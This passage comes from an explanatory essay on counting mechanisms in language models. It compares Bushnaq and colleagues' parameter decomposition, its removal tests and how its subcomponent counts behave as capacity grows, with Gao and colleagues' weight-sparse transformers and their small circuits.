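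This requirement should prevent the kind of splitting that occurs in dictionaries. Suppose a matrix passes on m, u and v unchanged, and a candidate decomposition replaces it with one subcomponent for algebra and one for geometry. The algebra subcomponent reads and writes along d₁ = (m + u)/1.41, and the geometry subcomponent along d₂ = (m + v)/1.41. When the input is d₁, the algebra subcomponent alone gives the correct output, d₁.

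If geometry is unnecessary on this input, leaving its subcomponent on should do no harm. But d₁ and d₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the subcomponent adds 0.5d₂, which makes the output 32% too long and turns it about 19 degrees away from the correct direction. The geometry subcomponent would therefore have to count as necessary on algebra text, which removes the advantage of splitting. Ordinary transcoder training does not test for this, because it never switches on a feature that the encoder leaves inactive.

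Splitting a subcomponent into two half-strength copies also doesn't help. Removing either copy halves their combined output, so both are necessary wherever the original was, and the decomposition would have two important subcomponents instead of one.

### The number of subcomponents stays flat

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their four-layer language model. They allowed the decomposition up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, but it used only 9,972. An average of 205 were important at each token. They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original limit. The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same, as did sparsity and reconstruction quality. By contrast, the number of features in use rose in both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders when dictionary size increased from about 4,000 to about 32,000 features.

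The growth exponent for the number of subcomponents is close to 0 over an eightfold range of capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with this method or its predecessor, including toy models with known mechanisms and a smaller language model. This is some of the best evidence so far that a count of parts can be independent of capacity.

The 9,972 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs, and the 205 that are important at an average token form 20,910 pairs. The capacity experiment didn't measure how many of these pairs interact, so it doesn't yet provide an interaction count.

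Counting the interactions is also harder than in a transcoder, because the original network's nonlinear neurons remain in place, and two subcomponents on either side of them have no single fixed connection. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one subcomponent's activity would affect another on a particular prompt. They warn that these values can differ from the effect of removing the subcomponent. Within an attention layer, they can calculate a fixed interaction strength from the parameters and some statistics of the text, but it varies with the distance between tokens.

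### Settings that still change the count

For a single prompt, the number of subcomponents depends heavily on how strict the removal test is. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents needed for one prediction, using two tests. The adversarial test searches for harmful combinations of the other subcomponents. The simpler test scales every subcomponent by its estimated importance, which switches off the unimportant ones.

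| Text so far | Prediction | Subcomponents in the graph, adversarial test | Subcomponents in the graph, simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 150 | 6 |
| The prince lost | his | 160 | 6 |
| < u , v | > | 158 | 14 |

Under the simpler test, the six subcomponents for "her" give the word a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But when an optimiser chooses which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability falls below 0.0005. With the 150-subcomponent graph, it falls only to 0.443. The six-subcomponent graph is enough to produce the answer, but it omits subcomponents that suppress competing answers.

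The strictest test isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose 100 inactive mechanisms each add noise of 0.01, randomly positive or negative. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. If an optimiser removes the 50 or so negative contributions, the total rises to about 0.5. Many of these mechanisms could then seem necessary even though the network isn't using them. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem during training by making the optimiser use the same choices for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise on each one separately.

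The result also depends on how long the optimiser searches. In the main decomposition, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition is therefore far from robust to every combination, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

Training also includes a penalty that can increase the number of subcomponents. One subcomponent may combine two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs, so the method penalises subcomponents for being important too often. The penalty for a subcomponent that is important on f tokens in a batch is roughly f × log₂(1 + f). Splitting a subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens into two that are important on 500 each therefore lowers the total penalty from 9,967 to 8,969. The removal test limits which splits are possible, but the strength of this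 penalty affects which of them happen, and varying the capacity doesn't test the effect of that strength.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count subcomponents or larger components made from them. A mechanism can span several weight matrices, each with its own subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by looking for a short description of which ones are important together. A setting, α, controls the trade-off between the number of groups and their complexity, and the researchers say they didn't tune it carefully. The grouping considers only subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that act across several tokens.

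The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A more accurate decomposition might need more subcomponents. The count seems not to depend on the number of subcomponents available, but it still depends on the accuracy required and on how "necessary" is defined.

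### Networks with few weights

A more drastic solution is to train a network whose own weights are easy to count. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The nodes of a circuit are parts of the model, such as neurons and individual entries of the residual stream, and the edges are the model's nonzero weights, so there is no need to learn a dictionary or choose its size.

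Gao and colleagues tested the models on simple Python tasks. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping performance at a chosen level, and replaced each removed node's activity with its average. One of the remaining circuits determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the point where the string ends.

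Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size gave simpler circuits but a less capable model. Increasing the model size improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

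These counts don't depend on a dictionary, but they depend on the size of the sparse model, the number of nonzero weights allowed, and how well a circuit has to perform. They also describe only the model Gao and colleagues trained. An ordinary model can reach the same loss with different mechanisms, or with the same mechanisms spread over many more weights, so we can't infer from the smaller circuits how many interactions an ordinary model has.

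Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside maps that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model, and back. Early results suggested that changes to the sparse model could produce predictable changes in the ordinary one. If this works more generally, researchers could use a sparse model's weights to study an ordinary network, but they would have to choose the sparse model's size and sparsity, much as they now choose the size of a dictionary.
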